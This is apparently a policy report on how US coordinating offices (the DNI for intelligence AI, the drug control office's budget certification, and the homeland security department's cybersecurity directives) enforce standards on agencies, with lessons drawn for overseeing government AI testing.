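AI testing could easily go the same way. If one agency has tested a language model for use on a classified network, others could save months by relying on its results. Defense One reports that ODNI's modernisation work includes a shared authorisation repository, which is a step in this direction. But an agency may well decide that its data and mission are different enough to need another test. Sometimes it will be right, because a model that translates news articles well may do badly on intercepted phone calls.

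### The DNI's legal duty on AI

Section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, as reproduced by congress.wiki, required the DNI to establish AI policies for the intelligence agencies within a year of December 22, 2023, and to review or revise them every year. The policies must include minimum guidelines for evaluating the models that agencies build or buy.

When an agency buys an AI model, such as one that translates foreign documents, the DNI's guidelines should specify how the agency develops performance targets and holds the supplier to them by contract. They should also specify how to monitor and audit the model, and when to retrain it, retire it or test it against attacks. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer the DNI designates, must also set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for qualities such as safety and fairness.

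Each agency must also have a chief AI officer, which gives ODNI a contact there. But the agency's head appoints the officer, "in coordination with" the DNI, and supervises them. The section does not authorize the DNI to inspect a model or stop an agency from using it, and it sets no penalty for an agency that fails to meet the standards. The DNI must give agencies budget guidance on AI, but its purpose is to help them acquire and use AI. The DNI must also speed up AI adoption, which could conflict with the duty to set minimum standards.

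In March 2026, ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, an ODNI official told Defense One. This was 15 months after the legal deadline, but ODNI may still have met the deadline, because the framework may have added to or replaced existing policies.

### The 2024 framework

The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued under President Biden, set a more detailed baseline for AI used in national security systems, including those of the intelligence agencies. It banned some uses outright, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights and removing human control from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

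The framework allowed other risky uses if the agency followed minimum practices. A use was "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to areas such as national security, rights or safety. For example, the framework presumed that using AI to classify someone as a suspected terrorist was high-impact if the classification was meant to inform a decision that could affect their liberty. A separate Defense Department directive covered autonomous weapons.

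An agency with a high-impact system had to start following the minimum practices within 180 days, by April 22, 2025. The agency had to write down the system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and check that the data suited the task. It then had to test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, someone not directly involved in developing the system also had to evaluate it. The agency had to train the operators, make particular people accountable for decisions and keep monitoring the system in use. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

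An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year and then renew the waiver. The officer had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to notify the head of the department and the President's national security adviser within three days.

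Nobody outside the agency had to approve the waiver. The national security adviser could object, but would have needed time and technical staff to examine it. The DNI's role was to publish a yearly count of the intelligence agencies' waivers, including how many were still active. If the DNI had reported 12 waivers, 9 of them active (these numbers are made up), the public would not have known whether they covered translation software or a system that identified suspected terrorists.

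The framework set a demanding baseline but gave the DNI very little power to enforce it. The agency that wanted to use a system had most of the control over both the tests and the waivers, so it could have granted itself a waiver if it was in a hurry. An honest and well-staffed agency could still have made good use of the framework.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The framework was in place for less than 20 months. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum behind the framework, along with "associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework was written to carry out the Biden memorandum, so the rescission almost certainly covers it.

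The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the old memorandum as outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum still requires AI to be reliable, controllable, and consistent with civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that it gives agencies little guidance on how to meet those requirements.

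EPIC has a point about the memorandum itself, which has no list of minimum practices like the framework's. It leaves the details to a new policy, due within 90 days (by September 3, 2026), that should follow the civilian AI rules "to the extent appropriate". Those rules contain minimum practices, so the new baseline could be similar to the old one or much weaker, depending on how closely the policy follows them. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, though agencies may have received an unpublished one.

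The memorandum has OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, rather than the DNI, write the AI policy. The heads of the relevant intelligence agencies only have to be consulted. The committee is an interagency body for the government's most sensitive computer systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out how it works and makes the NSA's director the "National Manager" for those systems.

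Within 120 days, the DNI, the NSA's director and the Secretary of Defense, whom the memorandum calls the Secretary of War, must together write baseline AI security practices and standard methods for testing AI systems. The security baseline is narrower than a safety baseline. It aims to keep AI systems confidential, intact and available, but a system can meet all three goals and still wrongly identify someone as a terrorist. The testing methods could do more for safety, since they should include ways to verify that a system conforms to requirements.

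The DNI's strongest new power is over suppliers. For intelligence systems, the DNI must, as far as the law permits, direct the termination of contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no company should be able to switch off or materially change an AI system US personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report them to two White House advisers within 30 days.

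A company with a large government contract has a lot to lose from this, while an agency that skips a test on its own system faces nothing comparable. The memorandum also states that it does not impair the legal authority of department and agency heads, much as Section 1018 protected department heads in 2004.

The DNI's duty under the 2023 law remains, because a president cannot repeal a law with a memorandum. That makes the law a more durable basis for a baseline than the framework was. But the law leaves most of the baseline's content to the DNI, so the baseline's value depends on what each DNI writes and whether the agencies follow it.

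### What the public cannot check

The public can read the 2023 law and the 2024 framework, but can't see how well agencies followed them. Under the framework, agencies sent their yearly lists of high-impact AI to the national security adviser. They had to publish their oversight reports, but only as far as secrecy allowed. The 2026 memorandum calls for a classified annex and for publication of the testing methods "where appropriate".

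Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of an intelligence agency's AI systems or the details of a failed security test would help its adversaries. But the secrecy leaves outsiders with almost nothing to judge by except reported compliance, and often they see only part of that. It also makes publication a much weaker penalty, because the people it might embarrass know that few others will see the evidence.

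The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, is one possible check, but it has weakened. Curlee and Feinberg write that its only real power was to expose problems, and that it lost that power when the administration fired its Democratic members in 2025.

### How insiders judge the office

Many of the most detailed assessments of ODNI come from people who ran it. Shedd calls the reform "a glass half full". He thinks the 2004 law is good enough and that the DNI mostly needs committed leaders, the President's support and another update to Executive Order 12333 to cover subjects like AI. As evidence of progress, he cites the Defense Intelligence Agency, where information sharing and joint assignments became priorities after 2010. Shedd was its deputy director and later acting director, so he is partly assessing his own work.

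Hayden and colleagues call the record "mixed". They think that over four administrations the agencies have become more willing to accept the DNI's leadership, but that the DNI still starts from a weak position and rarely tries to give orders. Hayden joked that without clear legal authority, ODNI's staff often had to "go forth and make stuff up".

Both articles appeared in a special issue of the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, for the law's twentieth anniversary. Wagner also worked on the DNI's side. Former officials know details that no outsider could, and they are unlikely to have invented the resistance they met. But someone who ran a weak office has a reason to blame the law, and people who helped build an institution tend to believe it was worthwhile.

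Curlee and Feinberg are much less generous, judging ODNI's effect to be "at best, modest" and giving its early directors part of the blame. They wrote in July 2026, during a political fight over the office's leadership, and a large part of their article is about what a new acting director might do wrong. Yet they agree with the insiders on the main facts. ODNI made it easier to compare analysis across agencies, but it had little power to make a large agency do something it opposed.

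### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The office itself was quite easy to shrink. It had nearly 1,850 employees in 2025 when Gabbard announced a plan to cut almost half of them, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. She called the office bloated and inefficient, and planned to close several of its centres. ODNI had already lost more than 500 people, nearly 30% of its workforce, since she took office, according to MeriTalk.

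Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence background, acting director. In his first round of cuts, Pulte fired 6 people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them to ODNI, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). A source told CBS that these people had no tasks or only outdated ones.

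Later cuts are harder to explain that way. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late June that ODNI had put a senior official on leave. Curlee and Feinberg write that Pulte also dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported data given to Congress showing that ODNI lost about 200 people between the start of June and late July, leaving it at just over half its January 2025 size.

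On July 28, hours before the Senate voted on a permanent director, Pulte announced a 30% staff cut. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, reported that a fifth, "near final" round of terminations was under way but that Pulte did not say how many people it affected.

The new director, Jay Clayton, took office on August 3, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Palmer (2026) writes in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, citing a New York Times report, that Clayton wants to return the office to its "traditional" functions, including coordinating the agencies. In November, Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) relayed an NBC News report that he was asking some former staff to come back.

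Some of this reflects one administration more than the office's design. Trump chose an acting director without relevant experience and encouraged him to start firing people. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) quotes Trump calling the office "unnecessary and or too big". Another president might have left the office alone, and Clayton changed course under the same president within a few months.

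Support for a smaller office is more widespread, however. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a cap of 650 full-time staff. MeriTalk reports that Democrats also thought ODNI could benefit from some reductions, though they criticised how the administration made them. A coordinating office tends to attract complaints about its size because its staff write policies and review other people's work, and the benefits are hard to see from outside.

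The Office of the Director of National Intelligence relies on borrowed staff by design. The Director of Central Intelligence's coordinating staff had the same weakness, but in 2026 it was the Director of National Intelligence who emptied the posts, within weeks and without a change in the law. An AI coordinator that borrowed testers from the agencies it oversaw could lose them just as fast, and the agencies would welcome their return.

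Rebuilding is likely to be slower. According to the NBC report, Clayton has focused so far on people ODNI had sent back to their home agencies. Congress repealed the transfer power in 2025, so he probably needs those agencies to agree to release them.

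## The US drug control office and budget certification

The Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), part of the White House, has more influence over other departments' budgets than a purely advisory council, but less than the DNI. Congress created it in 1988 to plan and oversee drug programmes that other departments run, such as addiction treatment and border inspections. Its director can tell an agency that its budget request includes too little for the national drug strategy but, unlike the DNI, cannot determine the agency's budget.

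The office is tiny compared with the spending it reviews. ONDCP's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* (2026) requests $21.8 million and 72 staff, while GAO's *Drug Control* (2022) put the federal drug control budget at $39 billion for 2022.

### From guidance to the President's request

The yearly cycle starts about 15 months before agencies can spend the money. Under the U.S. Code, ONDCP's director must send agencies funding recommendations by July 1 for the next budget year and the four after it. Each agency sends its proposed drug budget to ONDCP when it sends it to its own superiors, so ONDCP sees the figures before OMB does. If a request seems too low to the director, he or she writes back with the funding levels and programmes that would make it adequate.

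Under the law, the agency's head then "shall include" those funding levels in the autumn submission to OMB, with a statement of how the changes would affect the agency's other work. The director checks the submission and tells Congress in writing whether it includes enough money. If it does not, the director "decertifies" it.

The certification rules set no penalty for an agency head who ignores the director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), and a decertified budget still goes forward. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can cut a request that the director certified or accept one that the director refused to certify. ONDCP can appeal to OMB and the President, who sends the final request to Congress.

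ONDCP also has powers over money Congress has already appropriated. An agency needs the director's approval before asking Congress to let it move large sums between drug programmes. It can appeal a refusal to the President, and may go ahead if the director does not answer within 30 days. The director can also issue a "fund control notice", which tells an agency when to spend its drug money and on what. An official who disobeys can be dismissed, but only by the head of their own agency.

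Fund control notices give ONDCP some formal budget authority beyond certification. In practice, it operated much like a body with only certification power, at least in its first decade. GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) found that the office had never issued a notice, and its officials could not recall rejecting an agency's request to move funds.

ONDCP also runs grant programmes, which make up most of its own budget. Its 2027 request would transfer the main ones to the Department of Justice and the Department of Health and Human Services so that it could concentrate on coordination. Its total budget would fall from $464 million to $22 million.

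### The Pentagon's drug budget in 1997

ONDCP, then directed by retired Army general Barry McCaffrey, first refused to certify a budget in November 1997. The budget belonged to the Defense Department, which tracks smugglers' planes and boats and supports drug enforcement abroad.

According to GAO, the Pentagon had $848 million for drug control in 1998 and sent ONDCP a preliminary budget of $809 million for 1999. On September 24, McCaffrey asked for another $141 million, which would have brought the total to $950 million. The increase included $75 million for reducing coca production in the Andes, $30 million for the National Guard, $24 million for work in Mexico and $12 million for the Caribbean.

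The Pentagon did not add the money, and on November 6 McCaffrey told Defense Secretary William Cohen that ONDCP could not certify the budget. Cohen replied the same day that the amounts were excessive. He said the Pentagon already planned to spend $12 million in Mexico and would find it hard to spend more, and that it needed new authority from Congress before it could expand its work in the Andes. If Cohen was right, part of the problem was the Pentagon's limited ability to comply, which refusing to certify its budget could not fix.

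McCaffrey also wrote to senior officials in the administration and Congress, and the dispute reached the newspapers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight*, McCaffrey asserted that federal law gave ONDCP's director authority to direct the Pentagon's drug spending. An ONDCP official told the paper that the office was acting "to make a point". In Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997), the White House spokesman said that an OMB review could resolve the matter quietly, "and not in The Washington Post".

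OMB settled the dispute. ONDCP appealed for the full $141 million, and in mid-December the Pentagon said it would support more money for drug programmes. By the end of the month, the Pentagon and OMB had agreed on $883 million. This included about $75 million more for three of McCaffrey's four priorities, and the Pentagon agreed to put $15 million of expected savings towards the fourth, the National Guard. McCaffrey got a little over half of the $141 million in new money, or nearly two-thirds if the savings are counted.

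The refusal may not have caused all of the increase. The Pentagon usually finishes its budget in late December, too late for ONDCP's review, and the department had said in September that the final version might contain more drug money. Still, the increase went to programmes McCaffrey had named, so the pressure probably had some effect.

Congress eventually gave the Pentagon $937 million, only $13 million less than McCaffrey had wanted. This is weaker evidence for the power of certification than it looks, because Congress was raising drug spending generally. It gave a much larger increase to the Customs Service, whose budget ONDCP had certified.

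### What happened to the certified budgets

GAO followed four agencies through the same budget year: the Pentagon, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), Customs, and the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which funds addiction treatment. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 1998 budget | Autumn submission | Certified by ONDCP | President's request | Approved by Congress |
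|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA | 1,200 | 1,309 | 1,309 | 1,255 | 1,299 |
| Customs | 606 | 773 | 773 | 673 | 956 |
| SAMHSA | 1,320 | 1,438 | 1,630 | 1,360 | 1,481 |
| Pentagon | 848 | 809 | Refused | 883 | 937 |

All three certified budgets shrank before they reached Congress, although they stayed above their 1998 levels. Only the Pentagon's budget, which had been refused certification, grew during that process. One refusal is weak evidence, but certification clearly gave an agency little protection from OMB cuts.

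In SAMHSA's case, the threat of refusing certification led to a larger budget request, but the increase was less than half of what ONDCP had demanded. ONDCP wanted more money for drug treatment, and the autumn budget from SAMHSA's parent department, Health and Human Services, left it out. ONDCP drafted a letter refusing certification and demanding at least $450 million more, mostly for treatment. After two meetings, the department amended its submission to add about $192 million for drug programmes, and ONDCP certified the budget about a week later. SAMHSA officials told GAO that such a resubmission was unusual and a significant accommodation to ONDCP.

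OMB then kept the new treatment money but cut other funding for prevention and treatment to $75.6 million below the 1998 level. Something similar happened to the FBI when the DNI's office tried to give it more money for intelligence. In both cases the coordinator won money for its priority, but at least part of it came out of the agency's other work.

### A power used once

GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011) reported that, according to ONDCP officials, the Pentagon's budget was still the only one the office had decertified. No later decertification seems to have become public, but by law these notices go to congressional committees, which need not publish them.

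ONDCP officials told GAO that the power was nevertheless "valuable leverage" in budget negotiations. This is plausible, because refusals will be rare if agencies raise their requests to avoid them, as SAMHSA's parent department did in 1997. The Pentagon dispute may also have made later threats more believable.

But refusing to certify a budget carries risks for the director. McCaffrey's fight with Cohen drew a public rebuke from the White House, whose support ONDCP needs to win an appeal. The director also has to work with the same departments the following year. ONDCP officials told GAO in 1999 that they preferred negotiation to using their power to transfer funds, because recommending a transfer could damage their relations with agencies. Agencies that know this can ignore the director's threats to refuse certification.

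Refusals may also be rare because the office is easy to satisfy. In 1997 it certified 13 of the 14 budgets it reviewed, including three for which it had not received a complete submission. DEA and Customs both asked for less in the autumn than in the summer and still passed. ONDCP certified the State Department's budget even though it considered it only "minimally" adequate, since the department had requested more drug money for the Andes but not for Mexico or the Caribbean. GAO described the review as normally a subjective assessment, which makes it easy for a director to avoid a dispute.

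ONDCP's letters might show which explanation is right, though a count of refusals can't. The law requires the director to record every finding that a request is inadequate. A researcher could compare each agency's first request, the amount ONDCP demanded and the agency's final submission. If the threat of refusal works, agencies should move a good part of the way towards the demand, and further than they do when ONDCP only makes a recommendation. If directors are unwilling to refuse because of the consequences, many agencies should stay well short of the demand and still be certified. The researcher would also have to check whether ONDCP had lowered its demands in advance to match what agencies would accept.

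ONDCP issued no national strategy in 2017 or 2018, and GAO's *Drug Control* (2019) found that it therefore could not complete certification as the law required. If certification normally matters, agencies' budget requests should have drifted away from ONDCP's priorities in those years. Checking for this would be another test, but an imperfect one, because a new administration had just taken office and the government declared the opioid crisis a public health emergency in October 2017.

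### What the audits found

GAO has found problems with the review process since its early years. In 1993 GAO called the process impractical because the law required a small office to review budgets at the programme, agency and department levels. It also criticised ONDCP for threatening to block the health department's drug surveys, which ONDCP had no legal power to block.

Timing was still a problem in 2011. Four of the six agencies GAO questioned said ONDCP's guidance came at a difficult time. Three had received it after finishing their internal budgets. Five of the six rated the process somewhat or very effective at identifying priorities, but five also said ONDCP's guidance did not alone determine their priorities, mostly because OMB or their departments made the decisions. So agencies seem to find the process useful without treating it as binding.

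Agencies must also account for the drug control money they spent in the previous year, and their inspectors general, independent auditors inside each agency, check the accounts. This is a modest form of verified compliance, and it has caught errors. ONDCP learned from one inspector general's report that an agency had no proper way to track money it moved between programmes.

The penalty for not reporting is mild, though. ONDCP's *2022 Compliance Review Report* (2023) rated the State Department's narcotics bureau "fail" because it had not supplied the required signed statements and the department's inspector general had not reviewed its accounts. In response, ONDCP promised to work with the bureau and the inspector general on future reports.

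None of this shows whether the money reduced drug use. In 1998 ONDCP set 94 targets to measure the national strategy's results, but a year later about a third of them had no usable data. For example, one target was to reduce drug-related crime, but the FBI's crime figures did not show which crimes involved drugs.

The agencies' own targets didn't always match the national ones. Customs aimed to seize more drugs, while ONDCP wanted fewer drugs to reach the country. Seizures can rise because inspectors are catching more of what is smuggled or because smugglers are sending more. ONDCP officials also said they would not use the data to judge individual agencies, and ONDCP had based its 1997 certification decisions on funding and programmes rather than performance.

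More than twenty years later, the office still had gaps in its planning. GAO found in 2022 that the office's latest strategy had measurable long-range goals but needed a plan for evaluating performance. These audits mostly examined ONDCP's plans and procedures and did not score each agency against the national goals.

Overdose deaths are poor evidence for or against certification, because the spread of fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid, probably affected them far more than any budget review did. Almost 70,000 people in the United States died of drug overdoses in 2018, when federal drug control funding was $33 billion, and about 107,000 died in 2021. According to ONDCP's budget request for 2027, deaths peaked in August 2023 and have declined since.

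An AI coordinator with the same power could check whether a department had requested enough money for safety testing, and perhaps get the amount raised. It would still need other powers to find out whether the department ran the tests and fixed any problems they revealed.

### The National Cyber Director

Congress gave a weaker version of ONDCP's budget power to the National Cyber Director, a White House post it created in January 2021. The director reviews agencies' annual budget proposals and advises agency heads on whether the proposals are consistent with national cyber policy and strategy. The law does not require agencies to include the amounts the director recommends, and it has no equivalent of ONDCP's decertification notice to Congress.

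The director has made up for some of this by working with OMB. Starting in 2022, the two offices issued joint memoranda telling agencies which cybersecurity priorities to fund, and they planned to review the resulting budget requests together. ONDCP had similarly issued joint budget guidance with OMB and the White House's Domestic Policy Council in June 2010. An agency is likely to take a recommendation more seriously if it comes from the office that will decide on its budget request. But this influence depends on OMB's agreement, and OMB also has to hold spending down. The Department of Homeland Security holds the power to give civilian agencies binding cybersecurity orders.

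## Cybersecurity directives to US civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can order the Treasury and the Social Security Administration to fix security flaws in their computer systems, though it has no say over their budgets. It does this through *binding operational directives*, which are a nearly pure case of directive authority without budget authority. Evidence on compliance is unusually good because DHS can check some of the repairs itself by scanning agencies' systems over the internet.

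### What the 2014 law allows

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 authorises the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue cybersecurity directives and requires agencies to comply with them, as *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Secretary's department, writes the directives, including *BOD 26-04*, and follows up on them. In 2019 CISA was tracking 99 civilian agencies, from the Treasury to the Marine Mammal Commission.

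DHS must consult OMB on its directives, which have to carry out OMB's security policies without conflicting with the technical standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). GAO's *Information Technology* (2020), an audit of the directives, found that DHS often contacted NIST only a week or two before issuing one and did not always use NIST's comments.

The law also excludes national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or military command, and certain other systems that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies run. DHS therefore never has to impose directives on the systems that matter most to the agencies that gave the DNI the most trouble.

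The other big limit is that DHS cannot directly penalize an agency that ignores a directive. The Senate committee behind the 2014 law expected OMB to keep enforcing security rules through its budget powers. In terms of the condition for compliance, DHS has a lot of influence over the chance of detection, but OMB largely decides whether any consequence follows. When CISA officials described OMB's involvement to GAO, they talked about helping agencies that were short of money rather than cutting funds.

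### Scan, report, repair, rescan

The first directive, issued in May 2015, dealt with critical flaws in systems that anyone can reach over the internet. Attackers can typically exploit critical flaws remotely and easily. One example is Heartbleed, which let outsiders retrieve user names and passwords from systems that lacked the proper updates.

DHS scanned each agency's internet-facing systems for known flaws and sent the agency a weekly report listing the flaws, the systems affected and how to fix them. The agency had 30 days from DHS's notice to repair a critical flaw. If it couldn't, it had to send DHS a plan and then monthly updates until the flaw was fixed. DHS kept scanning, so it could see whether a flaw was still there without relying on the agency's word.

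DHS had issued eight directives by April 2019, and GAO's audit covered the five that still had requirements in force in December 2018. GAO used DHS's government-wide scanning data and closely examined 12 agencies chosen at random from those that had spent more than $30 million on cybersecurity in 2017. The sample therefore leaves out small agencies, which the scanning data include.

| Year (May to May) | Critical flaws repaired within 30 days | Median repair time | Average repair time |
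|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 days | 53 days |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 days | 18 days |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 days | 13 days |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 days | 34 days |

Over the four years, agencies repaired about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws on time, or roughly 69%.

DHS partly credited the early improvement to its clear deadline, which agencies had not had before. This is plausible, but the figures start on the day DHS issued the directive, so there is no earlier rate to compare them with. Some of the improvement may also have come from agencies clearing very old flaws in the first year, when the average repair took more than three times as long as the median. Still, the figures come from DHS's scans rather than from the agencies, which makes them better evidence than most of what exists on coordinating bodies.

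### Did the shutdown cause the fall?

Officials blamed the drop to 61% on the 35-day partial government shutdown of late 2018 and early 2019, when many of the people who fix security flaws were on furlough. A DHS order could not keep them at work once their agencies' funding had lapsed.

The shutdown must be part of the explanation, but rough arithmetic suggests it isn't all of it. A flaw's 30-day limit overlapped with the shutdown only if DHS reported the flaw during those 35 days or in the 30 days before them, a period of 65 days, or about 18% of the year. If DHS reported flaws at a steady rate, and agencies missed the deadline for every flaw reported in that period but otherwise kept up their 85%, the figure for the year would have been about 70%.

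The remaining nine points could have come from a backlog after people returned to work, or from a burst of new flaws at a bad time. Agencies' performance may also have already been getting worse. Monthly figures would probably show which explanation is right, but GAO's audit gives only yearly ones.

In April 2019, DHS replaced the directive with a stricter one, which gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix the next most serious kind.

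### Equipment that agencies had to replace

A September 2016 directive went much less smoothly. DHS gave agencies 45 days to secure firewalls and similar network devices that hackers had tools to attack. After six months, agencies had dealt with only about half of the affected devices. They reported finishing in October 2018, nearly two years late, after securing more than 11,000 devices.

CISA officials attributed the delay to two problems: many of these devices were so old that agencies had to replace them, and agencies couldn't just switch some of them off because their work depended on them. Installing an update on a web server, by comparison, may take an afternoon.

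A coordinator can have trouble telling whether an agency that fails to comply is unable or unwilling. Here, inability seems the likelier explanation. The same agencies that did poorly on one DHS directive fixed 87% of their critical internet-facing flaws on time under the other, in the same years and with the same lack of penalties. If they had simply not cared about DHS's orders, they should have done badly on both.

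DHS could scan for the 2015 flaws but could not see most of the network devices, and agencies may have worked more slowly on the devices because nobody was checking. Yet an agency that wanted to avoid the work could have falsely reported that it had finished, and many instead admitted that they hadn't. Five of GAO's 12 agencies missed the deadline and then sent DHS detailed plans every 30 days until they were done, which looks more like inability than defiance.

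A directive on email and web security, issued in October 2017, required agencies, among other things, to turn off an outdated method of encrypting email. More than 50 agencies could not comply because they depended on suppliers whose products did not let them turn it off, and penalizing the agencies would not have changed those products. DHS had to negotiate with the suppliers itself, and in September 2018, seven months after the deadline, it gave the affected agencies a temporary exception.

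By contrast, agencies had little trouble complying with a 2017 order to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Ten of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample reported having none. The other two found some and had removed it by early December, less than three months after the order.

An agency can be at fault for being unable to comply. If it puts off replacing its firewalls for ten years, it will be unable to replace them in 45 days. A coordinator that accepts every such excuse rewards neglect, so it needs other evidence of an agency's good faith. One of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed missed a deadline under another directive and also failed to send the required monthly reports. Writing a report doesn't take new equipment, so failing to send one is a better sign of unwillingness than failing to make a repair on time.

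Control over funding would have been useful here, more to help agencies comply than to threaten them. In March 2019, DHS suggested that OMB consider giving agencies extra funds to carry out directives, and that it examine their budgets to see whether they were using the funds they already had. A coordinator with its own budget authority could have done both without going through OMB.

DHS seems to have learned from the experience. In February 2026 it ordered agencies to replace network devices that their makers no longer support. Agencies have 12 to 18 months to do so, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026).

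### When DHS had to take agencies' word

GAO found that DHS had independently checked compliance with only two of the five directives, the ones on internet-facing flaws and on email and web security. For the other three, DHS relied on agencies' own reports. CISA officials said their scanners couldn't reach inside agencies' networks and that they lacked the staff to check by hand.

DHS closed the network-device directive based on agencies' claims that GAO could not fully confirm. DHS reported that every agency had finished by October 2018, but when GAO asked the 12 agencies in its review for evidence, two could not show that they had completed the work. Those two may have done it and kept poor records.

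DHS did look inside agencies' networks under a 2018 directive on "high value assets", the systems whose loss would harm an agency most. Its experts tested these systems for weaknesses and reviewed their design. DHS's own rules required at least 142 of these assessments a year, but it completed only 61 in 2018 and 73 in 2019. The programme's manager told GAO that DHS lacked the resources to do them all.

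The completed assessments found 196 major or critical weaknesses, and agencies failed to fix 160 of them within 30 days. DHS said that many such problems needed long-term planning, new equipment or training. The most thorough checks were therefore the ones DHS had the fewest resources to carry out, and they found the problems that agencies had the most trouble fixing.

GAO recommended that DHS check a selection of agencies' reports, starting where the risk was greatest. GAO closed the recommendation after CISA added such checks to its written procedures in April 2021. That change doesn't show how many checks CISA has carried out since.

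### Known exploited flaws

In 2021, CISA began publishing a catalogue of flaws that attackers were already using. *BOD 22-01* required agencies to fix each newly listed flaw within two weeks by default, or within six months if it was first catalogued elsewhere before 2021. An agency that could not fix a system in time had to take it off its network.

CISA does not grant waivers from its directives, although it invites agencies with difficult cases to discuss them. This is formally much stricter than the 2024 framework for AI in national security, under which an agency's own AI officer could waive the minimum practices. But according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies that missed the 2021 directive's deadlines faced no penalty. The directive also provided for a yearly status report to DHS, OMB and the National Cyber Director,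 but not a public one, so it put little public pressure on agencies that fell behind.

The directive also covered systems inside agencies' networks, where outside scans miss many flaws. CISA therefore wanted agencies to report automatically through a monitoring programme running on their own networks. This could in principle give CISA the same view of internal systems that scanning gives it of public ones, but GAO found problems with data quality. It also reported in 2026 that some agencies had not fully adopted the programme because they lacked guidance.

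An agency could also obey the directive and still get hacked, because the two weeks it had to fix a flaw were often too long. By CISA's own figures, attackers had started using half of all exploited flaws within two days of their disclosure.

In June 2026, CISA replaced its 2019 and 2021 directives with a single one. The new directive ranks flaws by whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports that the shortest deadline is now three days. CISA says it made the change partly because attackers' use of AI may leave less time between the release of a fix and the first attack. In return, agencies can put off repairing lower-risk flaws (CISA, 2026).

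An early test of the new pace came in October 2026, when attackers began exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites run on. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on a Tuesday that agencies had until that Thursday to install the fixes.

### The cloud directive and its poor results

In December 2024, CISA ordered agencies to adopt a set of secure settings for their cloud software, such as email and document storage, by June 2025. According to the DHS inspector general, 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). In the most recent figures, from February 2026, 78 agencies were still out of compliance. The inspector general described this as no improvement, though ten fewer agencies were failing.

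The share of flaws that agencies repaired on time once reached 87%, and only 24% of agencies now have every mandatory setting right. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that agencies have stopped obeying.

Compliance with the email and web directive looked much higher when measured by requirement than by agency. As of May 2019, agencies had met each requirement on between 83% and 99% of their internet domains, but only 6 of the 83 agencies in GAO's analysis had met every requirement on every domain. An agency with 100 settings to get right, and an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, would have only about a 13% chance of getting them all right.

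The cloud results are still worrying. Some agencies had not enforced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and others had not blocked outdated login methods. Either gap can be enough to let an attacker in. Agencies also have a weaker case for saying they were unable to comply than they did with the network devices, because CISA supplied the recommended settings and tools for checking them, and most of the work is reconfiguring software they already have. The work may still take staff time, and blocking outdated login methods can stop old programs from working.

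The inspector general concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation" of its directives. CISA can't punish agencies that fail to comply, but the law already requires them to, and results were much better under the same law from 2016 to 2018. The lack of a penalty therefore can't fully explain incomplete implementation. It probably matters most when a job is tedious and an agency can leave it half done without anything visibly going wrong.

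### Fewer people at CISA

CISA has also shrunk. An employee told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that the agency had lost about 1,000 people and was down to around 2,200. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the President's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more posts and $707 million. CISA's acting director had meanwhile announced plans to hire more than 300 people, according to a letter to GAO from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026).

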